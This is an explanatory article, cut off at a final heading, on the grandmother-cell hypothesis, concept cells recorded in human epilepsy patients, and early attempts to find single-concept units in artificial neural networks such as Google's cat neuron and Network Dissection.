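# Grandmother cells, brain-scan analogies and the Golden Gate Bridge feature: the search for single concepts in neural networks

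## Grandmother cells and how a brain might store a concept

A grandmother cell is a hypothetical neuron that responds to only one concept, such as a particular person's grandmother. In the most extreme version of the idea, that neuron is also the brain's only representation of the concept, but the scientists who first proposed such cells allowed for many per concept. Neuroscientists have argued about the idea since the late 1960s, mostly to reject it. Researchers who study artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind current AI systems, later asked whether any single part of a network stands for a single concept. In the best-known result, researchers at the AI company Anthropic found a pattern of activity in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they turned the pattern up, the model talked about the bridge constantly.

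People have meant several different things by "grandmother cell", so how much that pattern has in common with one depends on the definition.

### Neurons, activations and directions

A biological neuron fires when it sends brief electrical pulses, called spikes, to other neurons. Neuroscientists usually count a neuron's spikes over a period of time, and they say it responds to a picture or sound if the count rises well above its usual level when the picture or sound appears.

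An artificial neuron takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight set during training, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to the total, such as giving zero unless the total passes a threshold. The result is the neuron's activation, a measure of how strongly it responds at that moment. "Unit" means a single neuron, biological or artificial, whose response is being measured.

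Collins and Jin's *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* describes a model in which a single memory cell acts as a grandmother cell. The cell receives input from a thousand neurons that describe people, and each person activates 50 of them, one for each of 50 properties. The memory cell learns a person by setting its weights to 1 for those 50 inputs and to 0 for the rest. When that person appears again, the cell's weighted inputs add up to 50. An unrelated person shares only about 5 percent of the 50 active inputs by chance, which gives a total of around 2.5. A partial description with a quarter of the right person's properties gives 12.5. With a threshold of 8, for example, the cell fires for its own person, even from a partial description, and almost never for anyone else. Each input neuron, by contrast, helps to describe many people.

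Artificial networks consist of layers of units, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as input. A language model, a network trained to predict text, first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this list and adds the result back in. After the last layer, the model uses the list to predict the next token.

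Any list of activations is also a point in a space. If two units have activations 3 and 1, the point is three along and one up on graph paper. A thousand units need a thousand axes, but the arithmetic is the same. A direction in this space is a fixed pattern of activation across many units, treated as one axis. Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives how far a point lies along a direction, so the point (3, 1) lies 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). A direction such as (1, 0), which runs along one of the original axes, corresponds to a single neuron. A grandmother cell would give its concept a direction of this kind. But a concept could equally well lie along a slanted direction to which hundreds of neurons each contribute a little, and a researcher who recorded neurons one at a time could easily miss it.

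### Konorski, Lettvin and Barlow

The idea of a grandmother cell is older than the term. In 1890, the psychologist William James imagined a "pontifical" cell to which consciousness attaches. The physiologist Charles Sherrington rejected this idea in 1940 in favour of a "million-fold democracy" of cells. *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002) is the main account of what happened next, written by a participant.

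The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski made the first detailed proposal. In a 1967 book, he predicted that single neurons, which he called gnostic units, would respond to things as complex as faces, hands, emotional expressions and places, and that the units for each kind of thing would have their own region of cortex, a gnostic field. According to Gross, he drew on three bodies of work. First, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had shown that cells in the visual system become more selective from one stage to the next, and less sensitive to where on the retina a pattern falls. Konorski assumed that this progression continues well beyond the stages they had recorded. Second, experiments on monkeys had shown that damage to the inferior temporal cortex, on the underside of the temporal lobe, harms visual recognition. Third, Konorski knew patients who had lost one kind of recognition, such as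 that of faces, but kept others.

Within a few years Gross and his colleagues at MIT reported neurons in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex that fired selectively to hands and to faces. Konorski saw these cells as confirmation of his theory. Gross was more cautious, because even the most selective face cells usually fire to several faces, if more weakly. He thought the brain was more likely to recognise a particular face with a specialised group of these cells than with a single detector.

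The term "grandmother cell" comes from a humorous story that Jerome Lettvin, who studied frog vision at MIT, told his students. In it, a surgeon called Akakhi Akakhievitch finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, whether in the flesh or stuffed, upside down or in caricature. He removes all of these cells from the brain of Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of Philip Roth's novel *Portnoy's Complaint*. Afterwards Portnoy remembers the blintzes he ate on Thursdays but not who cooked them. He can still conceive of mothers in general, but not of his own. The surgeon then moves on to grandmother cells. Gross dates the story to 1967 in his abstract and to about 1969 in his text. The later date fits better, since Roth's novel came out in 1969.

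The story that gave the grandmother cell its name is oddly muddled. The cells respond to *a* mother, yet removing them deletes the concept of *my* mother. The story also describes 18,000 of these cells rather than a single one.

In 1972, the British vision scientist Horace Barlow made the serious case for the individual neuron in *Single Units and Sensation*, which set out five "dogmas". The first is that to understand the nervous system, one should look at how cells interact, and not at anything larger or smaller. The second is that the senses represent the world as completely as possible with as few active neurons as possible. The third is that experience and development tune neurons to recurring patterns. The fourth is that perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection of high-level neurons, each of which represents something about as complex as the meaning of a word. The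 fifth is that fast firing in such a neuron means high certainty that its pattern is present. None of these dogmas requires a grandmother cell, which Barlow thought inadequate because a percept has too many aspects for one neuron to represent. He proposed "cardinal" cells instead, a name he chose because cardinals are more numerous than popes and rank below them.

David Marr, who founded much of the computational study of vision, disagreed with Barlow's starting point. In a passage that Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow* reproduces, Marr granted that nothing else in the brain monitors the cells' activity, but objected that an account of the cells alone leaves out the theory of what they compute. This objection is fair and applies to any research that only lists which unit responds to what.

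Few people defended the grandmother cell in these years, but Gross found the term throughout introductory textbooks, often as a "straw man or foil" for the view that groups of neurons represent things together. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, counts it as a failed idea that nobody conclusively disproved, partly because nobody settled whether the cell should respond to one particular grandmother or to any grandmother, or whether it should respond to her voice and perfume as well as her face. Roy (2020), in a commentary on Barwich's paper, disputes that the idea failed. Barwich also distinguishes gnostic units from grandmother cells, because the latter belong to a model in which simple signals converge, stage by stage, on increasingly specialised cells. This is hard to reconcile with Gross's history, in which Konorski based the gnostic unit on the same model.

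### Local, sparse and dense codes

A neural code is the rule that links each thing the brain represents to a pattern of active neurons. *Sparse coding* (Földiák and Endres, 2008) sorts codes by the fraction of neurons that are strongly active at any one time. In a local, or localist, code, each item has its own neuron or small set of neurons, which represent nothing else. In a distributed code, several neurons together represent each item, and each neuron helps represent many items. A distributed code is dense if around half the neurons are active for a typical item, and sparse if only a few are.

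A group of 100 neurons, each either on or off, can represent 100 concepts if each concept has its own cell. If each concept is instead a set of three active cells, the group can represent (100 × 99 × 98) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 161,700 concepts. If any pattern of on and off cells can stand for a concept, the number is 2¹⁰⁰, or roughly 10³⁰.

The larger capacity makes the active concept harder to identify. In the three-cell code every neuron belongs to 4,851 sets, so a researcher who saw one neuron fire would learn rather little about which concept was present. Two concepts active together are also hard to tell apart from other pairs. If they share no cells, six neurons are on, and those six can be split into two sets of three in ten ways. A network can reduce the confusion by leaving most of the possible sets unused. In a related arrangement that AI researchers call superposition, a network stores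 more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions.

Földiák, in *Sparse coding in the primate cortex*, rated the three codes on these and other properties:

| Property | Local | Sparse | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of different states it can represent | Very low | High | Very high |
| Memory capacity | Limited | High | Low |
| Speed of learning | Very fast | Fast | Slow |
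| Generalisation to similar things | None | Good | Good |
| Interference between items | None | Controlled | Strong |
| Tolerance of faults | None | High | Very high |
| Items it can show at once | Unlimited | Several | One |

The "none" for fault tolerance assumes one cell per item. Földiák and Endres allow a local code to have several cells per item, which makes the code more fault-tolerant but reduces its capacity. With ten cells per concept, the 100 neurons can hold ten concepts.

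Whether a code counts as local depends on what it is a code for. Plaut and McClelland (2010), in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, illustrate this with a model of reading that has one layer of units for letters in particular positions and another for whole words. The letter layer is local with respect to letters but distributed with respect to words, because the word *time* activates four letter units, each of which is also used for other words. So a unit that responds to only one thing may still be part of the code for something larger.

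### Three claims in one phrase

Calling a neuron a grandmother cell can mean that it responds to only one thing, that no other cell responds to that thing, or that later processing uses its firing as a signal for that thing. Each claim needs its own kind of evidence.

Nobody can prove exclusivity, the claim that the cell responds to only one thing, because nobody can test a neuron on every possible thing. Plaut and McClelland cite an experiment on monkeys by Malcolm Young and Shigeru Yamane, who found one neuron among 850 that responded strongly to one face out of 27 and weakly to another. The cell may have responded to the person, or to some aspect of the face that happened to be distinctive among those 27. The same doubt applies to the most famous human case, a neuron that fired in response to photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston.

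Almost no one defends uniqueness, the claim that only one cell represents a given concept. Quian Quiroga, Fried and Koch (2013), in *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept*, point out that if an electrode finds a neuron for some concept, there are very probably others, because the chance of hitting the only one among billions is minuscule. Gross's definition of a grandmother cell also allows for many cells with identical responses.

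Readout is the claim that the rest of the brain treats the cell's firing as a sign of the concept. The idea has practical appeal because, in the model that Collins and Jin describe, later neurons can take the answer from one cell without decoding a pattern. But no recording of responses, however selective, can establish readout, because a neuron could track grandmother perfectly without anything downstream using its signal. Testing the claim requires an intervention, such as the one Akakhievitch performed on Portnoy. This is easy in a computer model. Plaut and McClelland note that if someone deletes the unit for *time* from the reading model, the model no longer recognizes *time* as a word, because only that unit's connections record that those four letters form a word.

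Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist and one of the few present-day defenders of grandmother cells, drops the requirement that each concept have only one neuron and relaxes the requirement that the neuron respond to nothing else. In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, he proposes that a neuron responds most strongly to one familiar category and more weakly to similar ones, and that the brain identifies the category when the neuron's firing passes a threshold. He cares about what the neuron codes for rather than everything it responds to. His account therefore depends mostly on readout, meaning how the rest of the brain uses the neuron's firing. Plaut and McClelland's sharpest criticism is that his evidence consists of selective responses, which are only indirect evidence about readout.

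### Objections and replies

A standard objection to grandmother cells is that neurons die, and if a single cell held the whole concept of a grandmother, the concept would be lost with it. Localists reply that the brain could keep several copies. If each cell works 99 percent of the time and failures are independent, at least one of two copies will work 99.99 percent of the time, and Lettvin's surgeon had to remove thousands. In *Grandmother cells: much ado about nothing*, Thomas and French (2016) found no reported case of a patient who lost the ability to recognise just one highly familiar object, and they take this as evidence that such cells have no causal role. The argument is strong against the one-cell version, since ordinary cell death ought to produce such losses, but weaker against a version with many scattered copies, because a stroke or tumour would hardly ever destroy all the cells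 for one object and spare those for other objects.

Another objection is that there are too many things to represent. Földiák and Endres argue that even billions of neurons, each representing one item, would fall far short of the number of stimuli that people can tell apart. Bowers replies that the theory only ever covered familiar things, so a person needs cells only for the faces they know, not for the billions of faces on Earth. Quian Quiroga, Fried and Koch estimate that a typical person remembers no more than 10,000 concepts. The medial temporal lobe, the region around the hippocampus that is central to memory, has about a billion neurons, which would leave 100,000 for every concept. Collins and Jin reach a similar conclusion from theory. The input to a memory system must use a distributed code because it has to handle any possible scene, but the cells that recognise what is already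 in memory need only be as numerous as the memories.

The objection from novel objects is harder to answer. Plaut and McClelland ask about the piece of toast that Bowers ate on the morning of 28 February 2009. He had never seen that piece before, so no cell could already have represented it, yet he presumably recognised it. A localist can reply that there is a cell for toast in general, but toast varies in its bread, browning and toppings. Wherever the localist stops adding cells for subvarieties, some difference that matters in some context will go unrepresented. If instead every past slice has its own cell and all of them help to recognise the next one, the knowledge is spread across many cells and the code is distributed.

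Bowers answered with another of their examples, a tulip. He suggested that a single unit for tulips at the top of the visual hierarchy can identify the flower, while all the neurons active at the lower levels represent how this particular tulip looks. The reply works, but it is a large concession, because it places most of what a person knows about the tulip in front of them in a distributed code and leaves the localist unit to supply little more than the label. The remaining disagreement is about whether brains have such labels for familiar things, and whether any later processing depends on them.

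The answer may also differ from one part of the brain to another. The anterior temporal lobe is important for general knowledge. *Controlled Semantic Cognition* (2026), a review of research on this region, describes work by Tiesinga and colleagues in which each item activated about two thirds of the neurons at the tip of the temporal pole. Such a code is very different from a grandmother cell, and the review contrasts it with the sparse code in the hippocampus.

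## Concept cells recorded in human patients

The best-known candidates for grandmother cells come from people with epilepsy who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. Drugs fail to control seizures in about a quarter of epilepsy patients, and surgeons may then consider removing the tissue where the seizures start. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) describes the procedure used when scans and scalp recordings cannot locate that tissue. Surgeons insert thin probes deep into the brain and leave them there for days or weeks, until the patient has had enough seizures. A bundle of wires at the tip of each probe, each wire 0.04 millimetres thick, picks up the spikes of nearby neurons. During this time, the patient can look at pictures on a laptop. Doctors choose the sites on medical grounds, so researchers can record only the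 neurons that happen to lie near the wires.

In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005), Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues recorded from the medial temporal lobes of eight such patients. They had earlier found a neuron that responded to three completely different pictures of Bill Clinton, and they then searched for more neurons like it systematically. Researchers now call these neurons concept cells. A concept cell responds to a person, place or thing across different pictures, and often to its name. It may respond to other things too, and other cells may respond to the same thing.

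### From screening to testing

The day usually began with a screening session. Patients saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, including some the researchers had picked after interviewing the patients. Each picture appeared six times in shuffled order, for one second each time. The patient pressed a key to indicate whether it showed a human face. The researchers then quickly worked out which pictures had made at least one unit respond.

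The testing session followed as soon as possible, because a wire can lose a cell's signal within hours. Patients saw three to eight different pictures of each person or thing that had produced a response. A typical session had 89 pictures of about 14 individuals or objects, and the researchers varied clothing, size and viewpoint as much as they could. If a unit had responded in the morning only because of a red dress, it should not have responded to most of the new pictures.

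### Which spikes belong to which cell

A wire usually picks up several neurons at once. Researchers use spike sorting to work out which spikes came from which cell, relying on the fact that one neuron's spikes tend to keep the same shape on a given wire. Software marks each time the voltage crosses a threshold, describes the shape of each spike with a few numbers, and groups spikes with similar numbers. Researchers accept a group as a single neuron if, among other things, fewer than 1 percent of its spikes come within 3 milliseconds of the previous one, because a neuron can't fire again immediately after a spike. If they can't separate the cells, they call the combined activity a multi-unit.

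Rey and colleagues describe a 16-minute recording in which a single wire picked up 17,439 spikes, which software sorted into five groups. One group, with 4 percent of the spikes, responded to Vladimir Putin. Another, a cell with 1 percent of the spikes, responded to the Taj Mahal. About a fifth of that cell's spikes, or roughly 35, came around the time of the Taj Mahal picture, and this response was invisible in the unsorted recording.

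Careless sorting can also make neighbouring cells with quite unrelated preferences look like a single "mixed" neuron. Quian Quiroga's *Invariance of Single Cells in Human MTL*, the supplement to the 2005 paper, reports that one wire in the left hippocampus picked up signals from two cells, one that responded to the actress Jennifer Aniston and another that responded to the basketball player Kobe Bryant and some other pictures. Without good sorting, the researchers would have seen one unit that responded to both Aniston and Bryant. Another wire picked up a cell for the actress Halle Berry and a cell for Mother Teresa.

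The sorting was often incomplete. Of the 993 units in the 2005 study, 343 were single neurons and 650 were multi-units. Many of the results therefore describe small groups of cells.

### The test for invariance

A unit counted as responsive if, for at least one picture, its median spike count between 0.3 and 1 second after the picture appeared was at least two and exceeded its average baseline by five standard deviations. 132 units met this standard, and they responded to an average of 2.8 percent of the pictures.

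Quian Quiroga and colleagues then tested whether each responsive unit responded selectively to a particular person or thing. Suppose seven pictures out of 87 show Aniston. The researchers start with a threshold above every picture's spike count and lower it step by step. At each step they note the fraction of Aniston pictures whose counts reach the threshold (the hit rate) and the fraction of other pictures whose counts do (the false positive rate). They then plot the hit rate against the false positive rate. The area under this curve is 1 if all seven Aniston pictures reach the threshold before any other picture does, and about 0.5 if the unit's responses have nothing to do with Aniston. The researchers repeated the calculation for 99 random sets of seven pictures and called the unit invariant only if the area for Aniston was larger than all 99 of the others.

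Fifty-one units passed: 38 for individual people, six for landmarks, five for animals and two for foods. The test is slightly too easy, because the researchers applied it only to people and things that already had at least one strong response, which most random sets lack. But that could explain only a handful of the 51. A bigger caveat is that the label "invariant" covers a wide range of results. The areas ran from 0.76 to 1.00, with a median of 0.94, and the Kobe Bryant cell passed with 0.78 although it also responded to other images.

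### Aniston, Berry and the Opera House

The Aniston cell was highly selective. It fired nearly five spikes on average for pictures of her alone and was almost silent otherwise. None of the other 80 pictures produced a significant response, and the area under its ROC curve was 1.00. Those 80 included pictures of Aniston with the actor Brad Pitt, which should also have made the cell fire if it simply stood for Aniston. A multi-unit on the other side of the same patient's brain responded to the couple but not to Aniston alone.

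In another patient, a cell in the right hippocampus responded to photographs of Halle Berry, to a drawing of her, and to pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, a role she had recently played. It did not respond to other images of Catwoman. It also responded to the written name "Halle Berry", which is the strongest kind of evidence in the study because the letters share no visual features with her face. Only eight of the 132 responsive units responded selectively to both an individual and the matching name, and for most of the others the evidence for a concept came from pictures.

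The Sydney Opera House example in the main paper is a multi-unit. It responded to pictures of the Opera House, to the words "Sydney Opera", and to pictures of the Bahá'í Temple in India, which looks similar. The supplement adds a single neuron that responded to both buildings. The patient had mistaken the temple for the Opera House, so the researchers scored the two as one landmark. That was reasonable, since a cell in this patient's brain can only reflect what this patient believes. But the researchers needed the patient's report to name the unit correctly. Judged by the buildings' actual identities, the responses to the temple would have counted as errors. "Sydney Opera House" is still an incomplete name for the single neuron, which also responded to Aniston with Pitt.

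### Why the discoverers rejected the grandmother cell

Quian Quiroga and colleagues thought the cells were too selective for a code spread over a large share of neurons, but they gave three reasons not to call them grandmother cells. Some units responded to more than one person or thing, including eight of the 51 invariant ones. The pictures shown in half an hour covered only a tiny part of what a patient knows. Finding pictures that activated the cells was also easier than expected if each cell responded to only one person or thing.

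A rough calculation supports the last point. If a person knows 10,000 things and each cell responds to exactly one of them, then a set of 94 pictures has a 0.94 percent chance of including the one thing a given cell responds to. About nine of the 993 units should therefore respond, but the study found 132 that did. The comparison is a little unfair, because the testing sessions reused pictures that had already produced responses and the patients knew the celebrities well, but the gap is large.

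The recordings are much harder to explain if each concept has only one cell. If exactly one of the billion neurons in the medial temporal lobe coded for Aniston, the chance of finding it among a thousand recorded units would be one in a million. Quian Quiroga told Quanta Magazine, in *Concept Cells Help Your Brain Abstract Information and Build Memories*, that if there were only one neuron per concept, he should quit science and take up gambling. The chance of finding a cell for any of 94 concepts, each with its own single cell, would still be only about one in 10,000, and the researchers found dozens of invariant units.

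### Estimating what else would drive the cell

In *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006) tried to estimate how many other things a concept cell responds to. They defined sparseness, *a*, as the fraction of the things a person knows that make a given neuron respond. A grandmother cell, which responds to only one thing, has *a* = 1/*U* in a person who knows *U* things.

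Waydo and colleagues first assumed that every value of *a* was equally likely, then used Bayes' rule to update on the recordings. For one neuron that responds to *r* out of *S* pictures, the average estimate is (*r* + 1)/(*S* + 2). For a perfect grandmother cell whose one picture was among 100, the estimate would be 2/102, or about 2 percent. One hundred pictures are too few to distinguish it from a cell that responds to one thing in fifty. To improve the estimate, they pooled all the units recorded together in a session, so that the many silent ones counted as well. With 1,425 units from 34 sessions in 11 patients, the average estimate fell to 0.54 percent, with a likely range of 0.2 to 1 percent.

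At 0.54 percent, a typical picture activates about 5 million of the billion neurons. If an adult recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 things, each neuron responds to between 50 and 150 of them. This is compatible with how selective the cells looked. A neuron with *a* = 0.54 percent that is tested on 88 different things has a 62 percent chance of responding to none of them, a 30 percent chance of responding to exactly one and an 8 percent chance of responding to more. So a neuron that responds during the test will usually respond to only one thing and look like a grandmother cell for it, even though it has dozens of other triggers.

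Waydo and colleagues regard their figure as an upper bound. A wire may have over a hundred neurons within range but detect only a few, and the ones that never fire are missing from the count. Familiar faces probably also produce more responses than unfamiliar things would. Another problem is that the estimate assumes every neuron is equally sparse. If that were true, a typical session should have had about 16 responsive units, responding to 18 pictures between them. The actual averages were 8 units and 16 pictures. Half the expected number of units responded to nearly the expected number of pictures, which suggests a mixture of broader and narrower cells. Collins and Jin used a different method on the 2005 data and also inferred two populations, one with a distributed code and a much sparser one of putative grandmother cells. The figure of 50 to 150 is therefore an average, and the Aniston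 cell could be well below it.

### The dispute with Bowers

Bowers used concept cells as part of his evidence when he defended localist codes in 2009. He wrote that a localist unit does not directly help to represent anything else, in a passage quoted in Roy's *An extension of the localist representation theory* (2013). A cell that responds to 50 to 150 stimuli does not seem to fit that description. Bowers suggested that Waydo's analysis allows for all 50 to 150 to be the same person, presumably seen in different ways.

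Plaut and McClelland replied that this misreads the estimate, which concerns distinct things. If each cell responded to only one thing, *a* would equal 1/*U*, and a value of at least 0.2 percent would mean that a person knows at most 500 things, which is far too few. The reply is right about memory as a whole, but Waydo and colleagues themselves suggested that the neurons might signal that something is recent or familiar, and that the system might have been tracking only a few hundred things at the time. A neuron could then respond to just one or a few of them. This would give Bowers's argument little support, because such a cell would not be a lasting representation of anyone.

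Plaut and McClelland also doubted that the recordings bear on his theory, since it is about recognising faces, words and objects by sight. Later evidence on timing supports them. Rey and colleagues report that concept cells respond about 300 milliseconds after a picture appears, whereas neurons in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex respond after about 100. Patients who have lost parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides also generally still see pictures normally. Most of the processing for visual recognition therefore seems to happen before concept cells fire.

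Selective cells also aren't evidence against distributed codes in general. Artificial networks that learn distributed codes tend to develop dense activity when similar inputs need similar outputs, because overlap helps them generalise. When similar inputs need unrelated outputs, as with faces and names, the activity becomes sparser, because overlap would cause interference. Plaut and McClelland would therefore expect some units to be highly selective even if nobody had assigned one unit to each face.

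In *Measuring sparseness in the brain*, Quian Quiroga and Kreiman (2010) argued instead that localist, distributed and grandmother-cell codes lie on one continuum and are hard to tell apart in real data, so researchers should measure how sparse a code is rather than argue over its label. They expected sparseness to differ between brain areas, with distributed codes in early sensory areas and sparser ones higher up. This is sensible advice for analysing recordings, but it does not settle how the code is read out, because the rest of the brain can use two equally sparse codes differently.

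Roy sided with Bowers and went further, counting cells for whole categories, such as animals or houses, as grandmother cells. Such cells certainly exist, but this broad definition removes most of what made the claim controversial. Roy also cited an experiment in which Moran Cerf and colleagues showed patients two superimposed pictures and let the firing of four selected neurons control which became clearer. Patients brought the target picture fully into view in 596 of 864 trials by thinking about it. So a handful of these cells carry enough information for a computer to tell which of two pictures a person has in mind, but the experiment doesn't show whether the person's own brain reads the cells in this way.

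### Names, associations and memory

Later recordings strengthened the case that the cells respond to meaning. A 2009 study, quoted by Roy, found a hippocampal neuron that fired for three pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey, for her written name and for her name in a synthetic voice. It fired more weakly for the actress Whoopi Goldberg. Another cell responded to Saddam Hussein in all three forms. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* (Kubska and Kamiński, 2021) describes an experiment in which patients saw blends of two familiar faces, such as Goldberg's and Bob Marley's. A neuron that responded to Goldberg fired strongly when the patient recognized the blend as her, but not when the patient recognized it as Marley.

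What a cell responds to can also change within a session. Matias Ison and colleagues found cells that responded to one thing, such as Aniston, and not to another, such as the Eiffel Tower. They then showed the patient a composite picture of the two. After a few viewings, the Aniston cell responded to the tower as well. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026) points out that in about half the cases the new response came as fast as the old one. If the tower had merely reminded the patient of Aniston, the new response would have come a little later. A concept cell's label may therefore be correct only for a particular person at a particular time.

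Associations of this kind may explain many of the double responses. A cell for Luke Skywalker also fired for Yoda, and the 2005 supplement includes a cell that responded to Aniston and to one of her co-stars in the series *Friends*. The supplement also mentions that the two actresses look alike, so the cell may instead have responded to their appearance. Recent work on the hippocampus and amygdala proposed that some apparent concept cells are "feature neurons", which respond to faces that look similar. Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that this work showed each picture only once and used a loose threshold for what counted as a response, and that the cells fired too late for visual processing. They cite a cell that responded to Mr. T, in photographs and by name, and to Dolph Lundgren, but not to Sylvester Stallone, although all three appeared in the *Rocky* films. This is good evidence against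 a cell for "*Rocky* characters", but it does less to rule out visual features in the many cells that have never responded to a name.

Groups of these neurons carry information that is not obvious from any single one. *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons* (Reber, Bausch and colleagues, 2019) reports recordings from 4,917 units in 25 patients who saw ten pictures from each of ten categories. A program that learned the categories from the units' joint activity could also classify pictures left out of its training. The same region therefore contains both cells that seem devoted to one person and a population code for broader categories.

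Most researchers in the field now connect concept cells with memory. The cells fire when patients recall a video clip without seeing it, and they can stay active for several seconds while a patient holds a picture in mind. Pieter Roelfsema's group found that the pronoun "he", when it refers to Shrek, activates the same cells as the name "Shrek", according to Quanta Magazine. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (2026) reports that the cells become active again during sleep in a way that reflects the content of a remembered episode but not the order of its events.

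### Whether context changes the response

In rats and monkeys, hippocampal neurons often change their responses when the surroundings or the task change, which may help to keep similar memories apart. Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues tested whether human neurons do the same in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* (2025). They recorded 737 units in nine patients. In each session they chose two people or places, at least one of which had already made a neuron respond, and wrote two short stories about each. In one story, the narrator visits the Iguazu waterfalls at Christmas and runs into Jackie Chan. Patients heard or read the four stories alongside pictures, then retold them from memory, and repeated this 10 to 15 times.

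Thirty-three units responded more to one of the two people or places, and 32 of them responded equally in both of its stories. A program that used all the units in a session correctly identified which person or place a story featured 84 percent of the time, but it identified which of the two stories it was only 46 percent of the time, when guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Patients saw the same photograph of Chan in both of his stories, which might have made the responses artificially alike. But they saw no photograph of him during recall, and even then none of the 22 units that the researchers could check differed between stories.

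Rey and colleagues suggest that the human brain distinguishes two meetings with the same person by activating the cells for that person together with the cells for the place of each meeting. This fits the data, though the study did not observe such combinations directly. The wires recorded about 35 units per session, so they would probably have missed most of the cells for the waterfalls or for Christmas. They could also have missed cells for whole episodes, if those are much rarer than cells for people. The researchers tested only familiar people and places, and nobody has yet run the same task in other animals, so the contrast with rats and monkeys may partly be due to differences between the experiments.

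The result also bears on a doubt that several neuroscientists raised with Quanta Magazine about whether these neurons have a single function. György Buzsáki noted that researchers have reported place cells, time cells, border cells and concept cells in the hippocampus, which has a limited number of neurons. Cory Miller compared such a neuron to a Swiss Army knife, with a different use for each task. In the 2025 recordings, 31 of the 33 units kept their preference when patients just looked at the pictures, and 16 of the 22 kept it during recall. Most units therefore kept the same preference across looking, learning and remembering, but the patients were in bed throughout and were not tested on navigation.

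## The search for concept neurons in artificial networks

Recording from an artificial network is far easier than recording from a patient. Researchers can read every unit instead of only the few neurons near an electrode, show the network a million pictures instead of a hundred, and repeat the experiment exactly. Many researchers borrowed the neuroscientists' procedure for finding out what a unit responds to. They show the network a large collection of inputs, sort them by how strongly they activate the unit, and name the unit after what the top few have in common. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, also describe a variant from 2009 that needs no collection. A program starts with a random image and adjusts it step by step to maximize the unit's activation, and the researcher names the unit after the resulting image.

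A unit's name can be wrong about specificity, which is how often the named concept is present when the unit is active, or about sensitivity, which is how often the unit is active when the concept is present. The top-ranked inputs give some idea of specificity, at least for the strongest activations, but none of sensitivity, because nobody examines the inputs far down the list that contain the concept but barely activate the unit.

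### Google's cat neuron

The first famous result came from researchers at Google and Stanford. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained a network with a billion connections on 10 million unlabeled frames, each from a different YouTube video. Training took three days on 1,000 machines. The network was an autoencoder, meaning that it learned to rebuild its own input. The researchers named the "grandmother neuron" as their inspiration and cited the 2005 recordings from epilepsy patients. According to *What one neuron knows*, an article in co-author Andrew Ng's newsletter, the Halle Berry cell in particular helped inspire the work. The researchers wanted to know whether a neuron could become this selective without labels, as might happen in a baby who sees many faces before learning the word.

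They tested every neuron on 37,000 images, about a third of which showed faces. For each neuron they tried 20 thresholds and kept the one that best separated faces from everything else. The best neuron classified 81.7 percent of the images correctly. In similar tests, the best neuron for human bodies scored 76.7 percent and the best for cat faces 74.8 percent.

The cat neuron became the famous one, although it had the lowest score of the three and got a quarter of the images wrong. Always answering "no cat" would have scored 64.8 percent, because that was the share of images without cats. The researchers also had a null model, which is a comparison system known to lack the thing sought. Theirs was the same network before training, and its best neuron for cats scored 66.0 percent. Picking the best of many neurons therefore explains only about one point of the cat neuron's gain over always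 answering "no cat", and training explains the rest.

Le and colleagues had also reversed the usual procedure by starting with a concept and searching for the neuron that fitted it best. They then used the top-ranked images as a check. Some neuron will always rank first in such a search, so the result depends on how well that neuron fits the concept.

### Network Dissection

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) used a score instead of a researcher's visual judgement, and compared their procedure to that of the 2005 study. They worked with image networks in which each unit applies the same weights at every position in the picture, so a unit produces a map of activations instead of a single number. Their images were labelled for objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, mostly pixel by pixel.

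For each unit, "Network Dissection" marked the positions where the unit's activation was in its top 0.5 percent, then compared the marked area with the area labelled as a concept, such as "lamp". The overlap score is the area that is both marked and labelled, divided by the area that is either. If a unit's highest score for any concept was above 0.04, the paper counted the unit as a detector for the concept with that score.

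This threshold is low. Suppose lamps cover 1,000 pixels and the unit marks 500, of which 60 are lamp. The combined area is 1,440 pixels, so the score is 60/1,440, or 0.042. The unit passes, although 88 percent of what it marks is not lamp and it misses 94 percent of the lamp area. But high scores are often impossible, because a unit marks only 0.5 percent of all positions. Even a flawless detector for something that fills 5 percent of them would score only about 0.1.

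The method's best-known example is an airplane unit. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) applied a slightly revised version of it to a network that sorts pictures into 365 kinds of scene. The training labels included "runway" and "hangar" but not "airplane", yet unit 150 had an overlap score of 0.09 with airplanes. A simple threshold on this unit then picked out airplanes in a different image collection with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on airplanes and on everything else) of 85.6 percent.

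The 2017 study also tested whether it makes sense to look for concepts in single neurons. Earlier work had suggested that random mixtures of neurons are just as easy to interpret. Bau and colleagues rotated the axes of a layer with 256 units, which replaces each neuron with a mixture of neurons but loses no information, because the next layer could undo the rotation. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80 percent. In this network, single neurons matched nameable concepts much better than random mixtures did.

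### Spider-Man and Halle Berry

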